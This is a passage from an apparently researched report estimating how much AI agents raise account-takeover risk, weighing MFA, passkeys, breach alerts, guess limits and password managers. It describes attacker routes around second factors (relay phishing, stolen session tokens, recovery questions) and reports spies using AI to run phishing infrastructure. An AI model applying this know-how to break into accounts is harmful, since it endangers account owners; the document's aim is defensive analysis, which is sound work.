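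Each company also sees only part of an attack. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but not how they use a competitor's model or one they run themselves. The firewall campaign didn't involve AWS's infrastructure, so AWS could study it only because the attacker was careless. A website's operator sees the login attempts but usually not the software behind them. No published case combines these views, which would be the best way to trace a guessed password back to the model that generated it.

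Companies choose which cases to publish, which makes the sample even less representative. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel it has found, not typical misuse. Suppose a company finds 1,000 malicious users, of whom 50 run autonomous agents, and publishes the ten most striking cases. All ten could involve agents even though 95% of the users didn't run them. Ordinary credential stuffing may affect many more people but would seldom be novel enough to publish. Security companies also benefit when customers worry about new threats, while AI companies have reasons both to show that they catch misuse and to avoid making their products look dangerous.

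Published cases can also understate the danger, because they leave out attackers nobody has caught and because investigations take months. The hacking cases in Anthropic's report go up to August 2026, and none involved the company's stronger Fable or Mythos models, so they can't rule out that newer agents have since made personalized guessing worthwhile.

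## How well second factors and passkeys hold

The firewall attacker got in through logins that asked only for a password. A second factor affects the success of such an attack far more than better guessing does. In Microsoft's study of leaked passwords, attackers who already had the right password got into about 1.4% of the accounts that also had multi-factor authentication. Attackers can bypass the second factor, however, and agents may help them more with that than with guessing.

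### Microsoft's commercial accounts

*How Effective Is Multifactor Authentication at Deterring Cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) studied accounts that employers, universities and other organizations give their members through Microsoft's login service. The researchers, all at Microsoft, started with active users whose accounts had shown suspicious activity between April 22 and September 22, 2022. Specialists reviewed logs from a sample of sessions to decide whether an intruder had gotten in. They confirmed takeovers of 1,525 accounts with multifactor authentication and 15,195 without it.

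Many takeovers never reach a reviewer. Meyer and colleagues therefore scaled up the counts with a method that epidemiologists use when people underreport something, such as drug use:

estimated takeovers = confirmed takeovers / estimated share of takeovers that the reviews catch.

They estimated this share from random samples of all accounts. It was about 2.6% for accounts with MFA and 0.2% for accounts without it, which gave totals of about 59,000 and 7.1 million takeovers. As a share of all accounts, that is 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without, so

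reduction in risk = 1 − 0.0079 / 1.0071 = 99.22%.

The scaling accounts for much of this result. The published figures imply that the two groups were similar in size, so the confirmed cases alone would give a reduction of about 90%. Some adjustment is reasonable, because reviewers may well catch a larger share of the takeovers on accounts with MFA, but any error in the two estimated shares also affects the 99.22% figure. Organizations that turn on MFA probably also take other precautions, which would make MFA look more effective than it is.

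In a second part of the study, which is more informative about password attacks, Meyer and colleagues examined 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords over the 30 days before Microsoft discovered each leak. They found 7,861 accounts with MFA on which attackers had tried the leaked password. The attackers got past MFA on 1.44% of these, or about 113.

Meyer and colleagues describe this as a 98.56% reduction in risk, but they had no comparison group without MFA. The figure is the share of attacks that failed, which is more useful here than a risk reduction because these attackers already had the password. In N × a × g × d, d is the chance that the right password is enough to get in, and the share of attacks that succeeded estimates it directly, at about 0.014 for accounts with MFA.

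The kind of second factor made a small difference. Attackers got past codes sent by text message 1.66% of the time, compared with 0.99% for codes from Microsoft's authenticator app and 0.97% for the app's notifications. Text messages were 40.8% less effective by the paper's measure, which compares failure rates, but they still stopped 98.3% of the attacks, compared with about 99% for the app.

These data are from 2022. Microsoft reported in 2025 that modern MFA reduces risk by more than 99%, which suggests little has changed, though the figure again comes from a company that sells MFA.

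### Bots, phishers and targeted attackers at Google

An average failure rate hides large differences between attackers. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) separates three groups of attackers in Google's records of login challenges from February to May 2018. These challenges are extra checks Google makes when a login looks suspicious, even for people who have never turned on MFA. The sample included 300,000 challenges to automated bots, 50,867 to people using phished passwords, and 453 to attackers targeting 214 individually chosen accounts.

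The table shows how often each challenge stopped the attacker. A dash means there were too few cases to report.

| Challenge | Bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a prompt on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Enter a code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Enter a code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Enter a code sent to a backup email address | 100% | 92% | – |
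| Give the backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Give the phone number on the account | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Give the location of the last login | 100% | 10% | – |

The figures for targeted attacks are the least certain, with a margin of error of 9 percentage points for prompts, 6 for text messages and 20 or more for the two questions. Bots had a 100% failure rate on most challenges, but Doerfler and colleagues note that some bots may only check whether a password is valid and never try the challenge, so a more determined program might do better.

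An attacker who guesses passwords in bulk, with or without a language model, most resembles the bots, because a correct guess doesn't give the attacker the code on the victim's phone. The phishers did better because they could also ask the victim for the code, and the targeted attackers did better because they had more time for each person.

Meyer and colleagues warn that Google's rates are not directly comparable with theirs, because Google's cover consumer accounts and count challenges, of which one attacker could face several. Still, the comparison helps explain Microsoft's low average. Text messages failed 1.66% of the time at Microsoft, between Google's rates of 0% for bots and 4% for phishers, which is what we would expect if most of Microsoft's attackers were automated. Google's 24% failure rate is a better guide to the risk for someone targeted by a skilled attacker.

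### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an attacker has an old password for each of 10,000 people and guesses altered versions of it. An older program finds 24% of the current passwords, about what Pass2Edit achieved, and a language model does 13.87% better, PassLLM's largest relative lead in this kind of attack. Suppose also that a correct password always opens an account without MFA, and opens 1.44% of accounts with it. If m is the share of people with MFA, then

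takeovers = N × g × (1 − 0.9856 × m).

In the middle row of the table, m is 41%, the share of Microsoft's enterprise customers that used MFA in 2024, according to ITPro's *Microsoft logs 600 million identity attacks per day*.

| Who has MFA | Older program, 10,000 people | Language model, 10,000 people | Language model, 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,400 | 2,733 | 27,329 |
| 41% | 1,430 | 1,629 | 16,285 |
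| Everyone | 35 | 39 | 394 |

MFA reduces takeovers far more than better guessing raises them. The language model adds 333 takeovers when nobody has MFA and about five when everyone does. Even a program that guessed all 10,000 passwords correctly would open only 144 accounts protected by MFA. In the middle row, only about 16 of the language model's 1,629 takeovers are of people with MFA.

The number of people attacked has no such ceiling. To get back to 2,400 takeovers when everyone has MFA, the attacker would have to try about 610,000 people. Software could feasibly do that, but each takeover would require trying about 254 people instead of about four. If preparing an attack on one person cost 16 cents, the price of the cheapest full profile in the earlier comparison, a takeover would cost about $41 instead of 59 cents. Many accounts are worth more than 59 cents to a criminal but less than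 $41.

The exact numbers are not very reliable, because they combine studies of different people. The 24% figure comes from old leaks and excludes everyone who reused a password unchanged. PassLLM's lead was measured against the best rival in its own tests, which may not have had a 24% success rate. The 98.56% figure comes from organizations' accounts and from attackers who had one leaked password, but an attacker who needs dozens of guesses gives the site more chances to notice.

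Multiplying the rates also assumes that they are independent. People who turn on MFA may choose better passwords, so the guessing program might find fewer than 24% of theirs. The top row is also too high for a site like Google, because large sites check other signals and a correct password doesn't always open an account, even without MFA.

The main conclusion holds even under a much more pessimistic assumption about MFA. If all 10,000 people relied on text messages and every attacker did as well as the targeted attackers in Google's data, the language model's 2,733 correct passwords would lead to about 656 takeovers. That is far more than 39, but only about a quarter of the takeovers the older program achieves without MFA.

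### Going around the second factor

The strong results for MFA mostly concern attackers who have only a password. An attacker can instead get the owner to complete the login, take over after the owner has logged in, or persuade the site that the owner has lost access. None of these involves guessing, so agents could make them more common without getting better at it.

A phishing page can ask for the second factor along with the password and pass both to the real site before the code expires. In the Google study, text messages were more vulnerable than phone prompts, probably because a prompt shows the device and location of whoever is logging in, so the owner may notice a stranger. Other phishing attacks use a genuine page and deceive victims about what they are approving.

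Criminals don't need agents to get past MFA, because they can subscribe to services such as Tycoon2FA, which supplies phishing pages designed to do it. The baseline for measuring how much agents help attackers should include these services. According to Microsoft, phishing that led to Tycoon2FA fell 54% in January 2026, rose 44% in February and fell 15% in March, after Microsoft, Europol and others disrupted the service. That left March about 22% above January.

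Agents can still take over much of the remaining work. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report used AI to research and register web addresses, set up the servers behind their phishing emails, send the messages and watch for victims. People stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. After a break-in, AI also helped the spies keep their access by automatically registering the spies' devices with the victim's organization. The case doesn't show that agents deceive more people.

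Cheaper labor could matter most for attacks on individuals. *New research* (Thomas and Moscicki, 2019) describes criminal groups that charged about $750 to break into one account. They often impersonated relatives, colleagues or officials, and kept trying for more than a month if the first message failed. Google estimated that only one user in a million faced this level of risk. If an agent could do the same for a few dollars, many more people would be worth attacking, much as Carlini and colleagues predict. No published trial has measured whether agents succeed as often as these groups did.

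An attacker who steals a session doesn't need to log in. Infostealer malware copies the token that a site stores in the browser to keep someone logged in. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Warns Infostealer Malware Is Stealing Claude Sessions, Risking Unauthorized Account Access* (2026) describes attackers who used copied sessions to get into Claude accounts and consume the owners' usage allowances without entering a password or a second factor. Anthropic canceled the stolen sessions, but that doesn't remove the malware, which can copy the next session when the owner logs in again. Ordinary malware copies the tokens, so agents are mainly useful for sorting them afterward.

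The kind of research that agents do well may be most directly useful in account recovery. A site that can't send a code to a trusted device may ask questions about the person instead. In the Google study, bots gave the right backup email address 27% of the time, probably because they had found it in leaks. Phishers got past the question about the last login location 90% of the time. An agent that finds such facts could raise d, even if none of them appears in the password.

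Security questions stopped 93% of phishers in that study, but Doerfler and colleagues think this is because victims often couldn't remember the answers themselves. Among account owners who tried to answer their security question during recovery, only 38% got it right. An attacker who looks up the true answer doesn't depend on the victim's memory, although the answer won't work if the victim entered a false one on purpose, as many people do.

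A backup email account is another weak point. Phishers supplied the code sent to it 8% of the time, twice their rate for text messages, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some had already broken into the backup account. If so, guessing the password to a neglected email account could let an attacker into a well-protected one. Google limits this risk by choosing the strongest challenge the owner should be able to pass and not offering an easier one after a failure, but this locks some owners out. In one of Google's experiments, 38% of users didn't have their phone with them when challenged, and 34% couldn't recall their secondary email address.

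Attempts by these routes are easier to count than successes. In the Microsoft data from spring 2025, phishing that relays a login made up 0.24% of identity attacks, and attacks on MFA itself made up 0.0033%. Those shares could badly understate how much these attacks matter. For example, if one spraying attempt in 100,000 worked and one relay attack in 100 did, a million attacks would include about ten successful sprays and 24 successful relays. Microsoft also reports that attackers are moving toward stolen tokens and intercepted codes as stronger MFA spreads.

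For now, agents seem to carry out only a small part of this activity. Microsoft (2026), in a summary of its report for July 2025 to June 2026, describes the volume of AI-orchestrated attacks as low and notes that people still direct most complex intrusions. But agents have much more room to raise d than g. If they doubled the rate at which attackers get past MFA, from 1.44% to 2.88%, takeovers in the example would rise from 39 to 79, while the better guessing program added about five.

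### How a passkey works

A passkey removes the secret that attackers try to guess or capture with a fake page. It uses two mathematically linked keys. The private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

1. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates a new random pair of keys for that site. The site receives the public key. The private key stays on the device or in an encrypted store that the person's devices share.
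2. At each login, the site sends a new random number, called a challenge.
3. The browser checks the site's actual web address and looks for a passkey that belongs to it.
4. The person unlocks the passkey with a fingerprint, face scan or device PIN. This check takes place on the device, and the site never receives the fingerprint or PIN.
5. The device signs data that include both the challenge and the address, and the site checks the signature with the public key.

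In short,

signature = Sign(private key, challenge, web address).

The device chose the private key at random from far too many possibilities to search, so a birthday or an old password gives an attacker no clue to it. For this route into the account, g is effectively zero whether the attacker has 100 guesses or 100 trillion, and a better language model doesn't change that.

Leaks from other sites are equally useless because each site has a different key pair. A thief who steals a site's database gets public keys, which can check signatures but can't produce them. This also prevents attackers from recovering sister passwords by guessing offline against stolen hashes.

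A fake site fails at the third step because the browser compares its address exactly and finds no matching passkey, even though the address may look right to a hurried reader. If the fake site passes along a challenge from the real one, the device still won't sign it for the wrong address. A signature from an earlier login doesn't work either, because the real site accepts only a signature on the new challenge. With a text-message code, by contrast, the owner has to notice that the site is fake.

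The best field evidence comes from security keys, small physical devices that check the address in the same way. None of the Google users who relied only on security keys fell for targeted phishing during the investigation, according to Thomas and Moscicki. The samples were small, though. Security keys stopped every phishing attack in the study by Doerfler and colleagues, but the margin of error was 28 percentage points, and only two of the targeted attacks involved security keys. The design of the login is a stronger reason for confidence than these counts. Microsoft's 2026 report lists passkeys and other phishing-resistant MFA among the best safeguards against attacks.

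### Passkeys on accounts that keep a password

Passkeys are now widely available. *Singapore expands Singpass passkeys to Android users* (Liang, 2026) reports that global adoption has passed 5 billion. That is more than half the world's population, so the figure almost certainly counts passkeys, since one person can have several. *UK rolls out passkeys for GOV.UK One Login* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the British government is offering them to the more than 23 million users of its shared login service. In Japan, the number of companies and services with passkeys more than doubled in a year to over 120, and brokerages worried about phishing are particularly interested, according to *「パスキー」導入企業・サービスが120を突破、フィッシング詐欺抑止に証券会社から注目* (ケータイ Watch, 2026).

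Passkeys are still not widely used. They account for fewer than three in ten logins even at Google, the leading site in a ranking by the password manager company Dashlane (2026). Passkey logins have doubled in Dashlane's data, but *Passkey Authentications Double but Adoption Still Slow* (Muncaster, 2026) describes adoption as still low. *The people who know passkeys best are still typing passwords* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the security companies Yubico and Okta in which 87% of security professionals knew about passkeys, yet 43% still logged in to work with passwords.

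Adoption figures can also overstate protection, because adding a passkey doesn't necessarily remove the password, and an attacker can still choose the password option on the login page. Suppose all 10,000 people in the example created passkeys but kept their passwords, with no second factor on the password login. The language model's guesses would still open 2,733 accounts. If half of these people then disabled their passwords, the expected number would fall to about 1,366. People used to logging in with a passkey may find a sudden request for a password odd, which helps somewhat against phishing but not against guessing.

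Recovery causes the same problem even after a site stops using passwords. If a site lets anyone who controls an email account replace a lost passkey, an attacker can target that account, which may have a guessable password. The account that synchronizes passkeys between a person's devices needs particular care, because someone who takes it over and passes its recovery checks might get all of them. An owner who sets up a second passkey on a separate device before losing the first can recover without using a weaker method.

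A passkey also protects only the login. An infostealer on the owner's computer can copy the session after the owner signs in, just as it could after a password login. Sites can end sessions sooner, or ask for the passkey again before a payment or a change to the recovery settings. An intruder with a copied session could then still read messages, but would find it harder to move money or lock the owner out.

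## Breach monitoring, guess limits and password managers

If a site still accepts passwords, an account's safety depends on whether an attacker can look up or guess its password. A random password from a password manager prevents both, but only about a third of US adults use a manager. Sites and browsers can also check passwords against known leaks, though in Google's trial of such a check, only 26% of warnings led to a new password. Limits on login attempts help a lot against guesses based on personal data, but very little against a leaked password that still works.

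### Checking a password without revealing it

*Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for a browser to check people's passwords against a company's list of leaked ones without revealing them to the company, which would otherwise collect millions of working passwords. Google released this method as a Chrome extension.

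1. The service hashes every leaked pair of username and password and scrambles the result with a secret key, k. It sorts the pairs into about 65,000 groups according to the first part of each username's hash.
2. When someone logs in, the browser hashes that person's own pair to get a value h. It disguises h with a random number, r, and sends the disguised value along with the group number.
3. The service applies its key to the disguised value and sends it back with all the scrambled entries in that group.
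4. The browser removes the disguise and looks for the result among the entries.

The last step works because the order of the two operations doesn't matter:

((h<sup>r</sup>)<sup>k</sup>)<sup>1/r</sup> = h<sup>k</sup>.

The service never receives h, so it can identify only the group the username belongs to. With 3.36 billion leaked pairs, each group has about 51,000 entries. The browser can't read the other entries because it doesn't have the key.

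Some earlier services revealed more about the password. One design sends the first few characters of the password's own hash, which rules out most other passwords. *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials* (2019) showed in simulations that someone who knew the username and intercepted a query to the services then in use could guess the password more easily.

Protecting privacy makes breach checks slower and more expensive. The median check took 8.5 seconds, although people could keep browsing while it ran. Thomas and colleagues estimated that serving 500,000 users would cost $85,500 a year, or about 17 cents per user, and that doubling the size of the groups would nearly double the cost.

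### What people did after a warning

Nearly 670,000 people installed the extension in February and early March 2019. It checked 21 million logins, and 1.5% of them used a leaked username and password. That share is a lower bound, because the extension counted each leaked login once but other logins every time. It is also well below the 6.9% of leaked passwords that still worked in Google's earlier study, perhaps because the volunteers were more careful than most people or because many exposed accounts are dormant. The share of logins using leaked credentials was 0.2% to 0.3% on government and financial sites but 6.3% on entertainment sites such as video streaming services.

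Of the 316,531 warnings, 26.1% led to a new password. People told the extension to ignore another 25.7%. The remaining 48% had no recorded outcome by the end of the 28-day study.

Not all of the 74% of warnings with no recorded password change were refusals. Someone who saw a warning on the last day of the study had little time to act, and the extension would have missed a change made on a phone unless the person later logged in on the computer. On the other hand, a mistyped password could briefly register as a change, and people who install a security extension are probably more willing than most to follow its advice.

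Some people may have decided that an account wasn't worth the trouble. Users ignored 14% to 20% of warnings on most kinds of large site, but the overall figure is higher, so they must have ignored warnings more often on smaller sites, where they may have had less to lose. Thomas and colleagues also suggest that some people shared the account with others, or gave up because the extension couldn't take them to the password-change page.

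People say they respond much more often. AlbanyCEO's *Survey Finds 2 in 3 Americans Still Use Predictable Password Patterns* (2026) reports a survey of 1,500 US adults. Among those who had received a notification, 73% said they changed their password immediately and 22% said they did so eventually. The notifications may have differed from Google's, but the measured 26% is a better guide to behavior than self-reports, which depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

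If 26% of exposed people change their passwords, credential stuffing that would have opened 6.9% of accounts still opens about 5.1%. A site can prevent many more of these break-ins by refusing the leaked password until the owner replaces it.

Even a forced password change works only for leaks that the service knows about. *PASSREFINDER-FL* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 207 days to discover a breach in 2022. Until then, the thief can use the passwords and no check will flag them.

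### Slightly altered passwords

An exact-match check warns someone who reuses "Shark0301" but not someone who changes it to "shark03". Similar passwords have unrelated hashes, so the service can't detect the similarity.

*Might I Get Pwned* (Pal, Islam and colleagues, 2021) describes a service that warns people when their password resembles a leaked one. The service generates likely variations of each leaked password in advance and stores them, and the browser can also generate variations of the password the person is using. The person gets a warning if anything in the two sets matches.

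To test this, they simulated attacks with Pass2Path, the 2019 program that guesses altered passwords. The simulated attacker knew about the check and skipped any guess it would have flagged. The table shows how many passwords the attacker still found.

| Type of check | 10 guesses | 100 guesses | 1,000 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 10.1% | 13.4% | 16.3% |
| Service stores 10 variations | 2.8% | 5.0% | 7.9% |
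| Service stores 100 variations | 1.9% | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| Service stores 10, browser generates 10 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The best version of the check cuts the attacker's success within ten guesses by 94%, but only if everyone who gets a warning switches to a safe password. If only 26% did, the success rate would fall from 10.1% to about 7.6%. The attack, Pass2Path, was fairly weak by current standards, since it came last among the five models in Li and Wang's comparison. A stronger model might guess more of the passwords that the check misses.

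The best version also wrongly flagged 2.9% of the passwords that Pass2Path could not guess within 1,000 tries. If 16.3% of people have a vulnerable password and the check catches 90% of those, about one warning in seven would be a false alarm. An exact check needs 15 gigabytes of storage, compared with about 200 for this version and 1,500 for the one with 100 stored variations.

A more serious drawback is that the service can help attackers. Someone who submits many guesses for a username can learn which password has leaked, and a warning about a similar password narrows the search. In a simulation with 1,000 queries per username, the attack found 6.6% of leaked passwords with an exact check and 17.2% with 100 stored variations. Removing the 10,000 most popular passwords and their variations from the database reduced the 17.2% to 4.9%.

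The internet security company Cloudflare has deployed a more cautious version, with eight stored variations and none from the browser. It flags 20% more logins than an exact check, although some of the extra logins are typing errors or attacks. Its protection is probably closer to the second row of the table than to the 94% reduction. Cloudflare used only leaks that were already easy to find on criminal forums, so attackers had little to gain from querying the service.

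### Limits on login attempts

A guess limit helps less when the successful guesses come early. The table combines several published tests to show what share of the attacks that succeed within 1,000 guesses would fail if the limit were 100 or 10.

| What the attacker uses | Success with 10 guesses | With 100 | With 1,000 | Lost by cutting 1,000 to 100 | Lost by cutting 1,000 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
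| Popular passwords | 1.6% | 3.4% | 6.6% | 49% | 75% |
| Personal data, Chinese ticket site | 11.2% | 21.4% | 28.9% | 26% | 61% |
| Personal data, English-language task site | 6.0% | 9.5% | 13.5% | 29% | 56% |
| Sister password, altered | 10.1% | 13.4% | 16.3% | 18% | 38% |
| Sister password, altered or unchanged | 43% | 47% | 51% | 8% | 16% |

The first row comes from Pal and colleagues' simulation of queries to a leak-checking service, but the arithmetic is the same at a login page. The personal-data rows use RFGuess's results, and the last row uses KNNGuess's results for ordinary users. The rows cover different people, so only the losses within each row are comparable.

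Cutting a site's limit from 100 guesses to ten could more than cancel the gain from a better guessing program. With personal data, PassLLM's largest relative lead over an older program was 46%. On the Chinese ticket site, a program 46% better than the older RFGuess would find about 16% of passwords within ten guesses, assuming it kept the same lead with so few guesses. That is less than the 21% RFGuess finds within 100.

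The limit does far less against leaked passwords, since credential stuffing needs only one guess per account.

A limit on guesses per account also does little against password spraying. An attacker who tried only the ticket site's most popular password on 10,000 accounts would get into about 30, and no account would have more than one failed login. Trying the ten most popular passwords would get the attacker into about 126, according to figures reproduced by Holthouse and colleagues. Sites can count failures across many accounts from the same network address, but attackers can change addresses, as the agents in Google's six-hour case did without an operator.

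Banning popular passwords works better against spraying. In the simulation by Pal and colleagues, excluding the 10,000 most popular passwords reduced the share that 100 generic guesses could find from 3.4% to 0.03%. The benefit on a real site would be smaller, because people who can't use a popular password may choose the same replacements.

Strict guess limits can lock out account owners who forget which password they used. Anyone who knows a username can also lock its owner out on purpose by entering wrong passwords. Limits therefore work best when the site slows down suspicious attempts without blocking the owner's usual device.

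### Detection across sites and decoy passwords

If the first password an attacker tries is correct, a single site has little evidence of credential stuffing. Several sites together might detect that someone has been trying the same password on all of a user's accounts. Wang and Reiter propose that each site keep a protected record of passwords from suspicious failed logins. When an unusual login arrives with the correct password, the site privately queries the others to count how many have that password on record. If enough do, it treats the login as an attack.

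The evidence is theoretical. No dataset shows how people and attackers behave across many sites, so Wang and Reiter modeled an ideal attacker and a very forgetful user. In that model, their method beat ordinary login checks under a wide range of assumptions. By design, it can't catch the first few attempts. It also looks for identical passwords, so it could miss an attacker who guesses a different variation on each site. Wang and Reiter suggested treating some similar passwords as the same but did not test this. Kim and colleagues argue that the heavy encryption and the need to collect usernames discourage sites from taking part.

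Honeywords are decoy passwords that a site stores alongside the real one. The account's owner doesn't know them, so a login attempt with a decoy suggests that someone has stolen the password database. Honeywords could reveal a breach months earlier, giving attackers less time to use the stolen passwords on other sites, though they don't stop attackers from guessing passwords at the login page.

Personalization weakens the defense of hiding a real password among decoys, since an attacker who knows a person's other passwords can often tell which entry is real. With 19 decoys, an attacker choosing at random would pick the real password one time in 20. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) found that an attacker with this knowledge succeeded 54% of the time against the best decoys and 58% against decoys from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.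 About 43% of accounts were especially easy, mostly because the owner had used the same password elsewhere, and most methods of generating decoys almost never caught the attacker on those accounts.

More convincing decoys also cause more false alarms. With the method that had the 54% rate, someone who knew the real password but hadn't stolen anything could set off an alarm within 1,000 guesses 89% of the time. *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (Das and Kundu, 2025) reports that no major login platform has adopted honeywords in more than a decade.

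### Random passwords from a password manager

A password manager can generate and store a different random password for each account. Nothing an agent learns about the owner, including passwords leaked from other sites, helps it guess a random password.

Random passwords also resist offline guessing. A password of eight random letters and digits has about 2.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> possibilities. Das and Kundu assume a speed of 200,000 guesses a second for one slow hash function, and trying every possibility at that speed would take about 35 years. At the same speed, an attacker could try the five billion passwords people are most likely to choose in seven hours. Password managers usually generate passwords longer than eight characters.

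Password manager use has grown but is still low. Wang and Reiter cite surveys in which 12% of US adults had ever used a manager in 2016 and 24% reported using one in 2019. The review site Security.org put the share at 36% in its *2024 Password Manager Industry Report and Statistics*, only two points higher than a year earlier. In the same survey, 51% said they memorized their passwords.

Having a manager doesn't ensure that every password is random, because people can use it to store their old ones. *2 in 3 Americans Are Still Making These Obvious and Dangerous Password Mistakes* (2026), from PasswordManager.com, which commissioned the survey that AlbanyCEO reported, found that 84% of adults don't use a unique password for every account. If 36% use a manager and 84% reuse at least one password, at least 20% of adults must do both, which is more than half of those with a manager. The two surveys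 asked different people, so this is only a rough estimate.

Managers also concentrate risk, because one infostealer can copy every password saved in a browser.

### What the US guideline requires

NIST published the final version of its current guideline, SP 800-63B-4, in July 2025 as part of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025).

NIST's guideline requires sites to compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords and reject any match. NIST wants the list to cover the guesses an attacker would probably make before reaching the attempt limit, and sees little benefit in a much longer one. Sites compare the whole password, not words or names within it, so a password that combines an uncommon name with a birth year can pass. A slightly altered version of the owner's leaked password can pass too. Sites must also help people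 choose a strong password, partly to discourage trivial changes to a rejected one, but they don't have to check for similarity.

When an account reaches the limit of 100 consecutive failed logins, the site must disable the password until the owner sets up access again. NIST chose 100 to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account. A successful login should clear earlier failures, so an attacker may get far more than 100 guesses over a year if the owner logs in often. An attacker's success rate can therefore exceed the rate for 100 guesses, even on a site that follows the rules.

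Other requirements deal more directly with reuse. Sites must force a password change when there is evidence of compromise, which avoids relying on people to act on a warning. They must also allow password managers and autofill. A password needs at least 15 characters if it is the only protection on an account, or eight if there is also a second factor. The longer minimum would rule out many of people's old favorite passwords, but they could still reach it by adding personal data.

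### Which measures take away the agent's advantage

An agent could help an attacker find personal data, guess better or attack more people. The table ranks the measures by how much of that help they make useless, assuming sites and account owners apply them fully.

| Rank | Measure | What the agent loses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random password for every account | All benefit from personal data and better guessing | Phishing, infostealers and account recovery |
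| 2 | Check for similar passwords, with a forced change | Most of the benefit from guessing altered versions of known leaks | Guesses from personal data and unknown leaks |
| 3 | Limit of ten guesses instead of 100 | About 37% to 48% of successes with personal data, and 25% with an altered password | Passwords it guesses early |
| 4 | Exact leak check, with a forced change | Stuffing with known leaks on a larger number of people | Altered passwords |
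| 5 | Blocklist of popular passwords | Spraying on a larger number of people | Personalized guesses |
| 6 | Detection across sites | Possibly some large stuffing campaigns | The first few attempts, and sites that don't take part |
| 7 | Honeywords | Nothing at the login page | Almost everything, except some use of newly stolen databases |

The exact check would rank much higher if the ranking were based on total takeovers prevented. In Li and Wang's tests, about three-fifths of the successes against ordinary users came from passwords reused unchanged. Conventional software already exploits those passwords, so removing them reduces the harm from all attackers but does little to reduce the additional harm that only an agent could cause.

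Measures that make attacks less successful can also reduce the number of people worth attacking. In the earlier example, spending 16 cents on research per person paid off for accounts worth more than $5.33. On the Chinese ticket site, cutting the limit from 100 guesses to ten reduced success by 48%. The same reduction in the earlier example would raise the break-even value to about $10, so the attacker would lose money on accounts worth between $5.33 and that amount.
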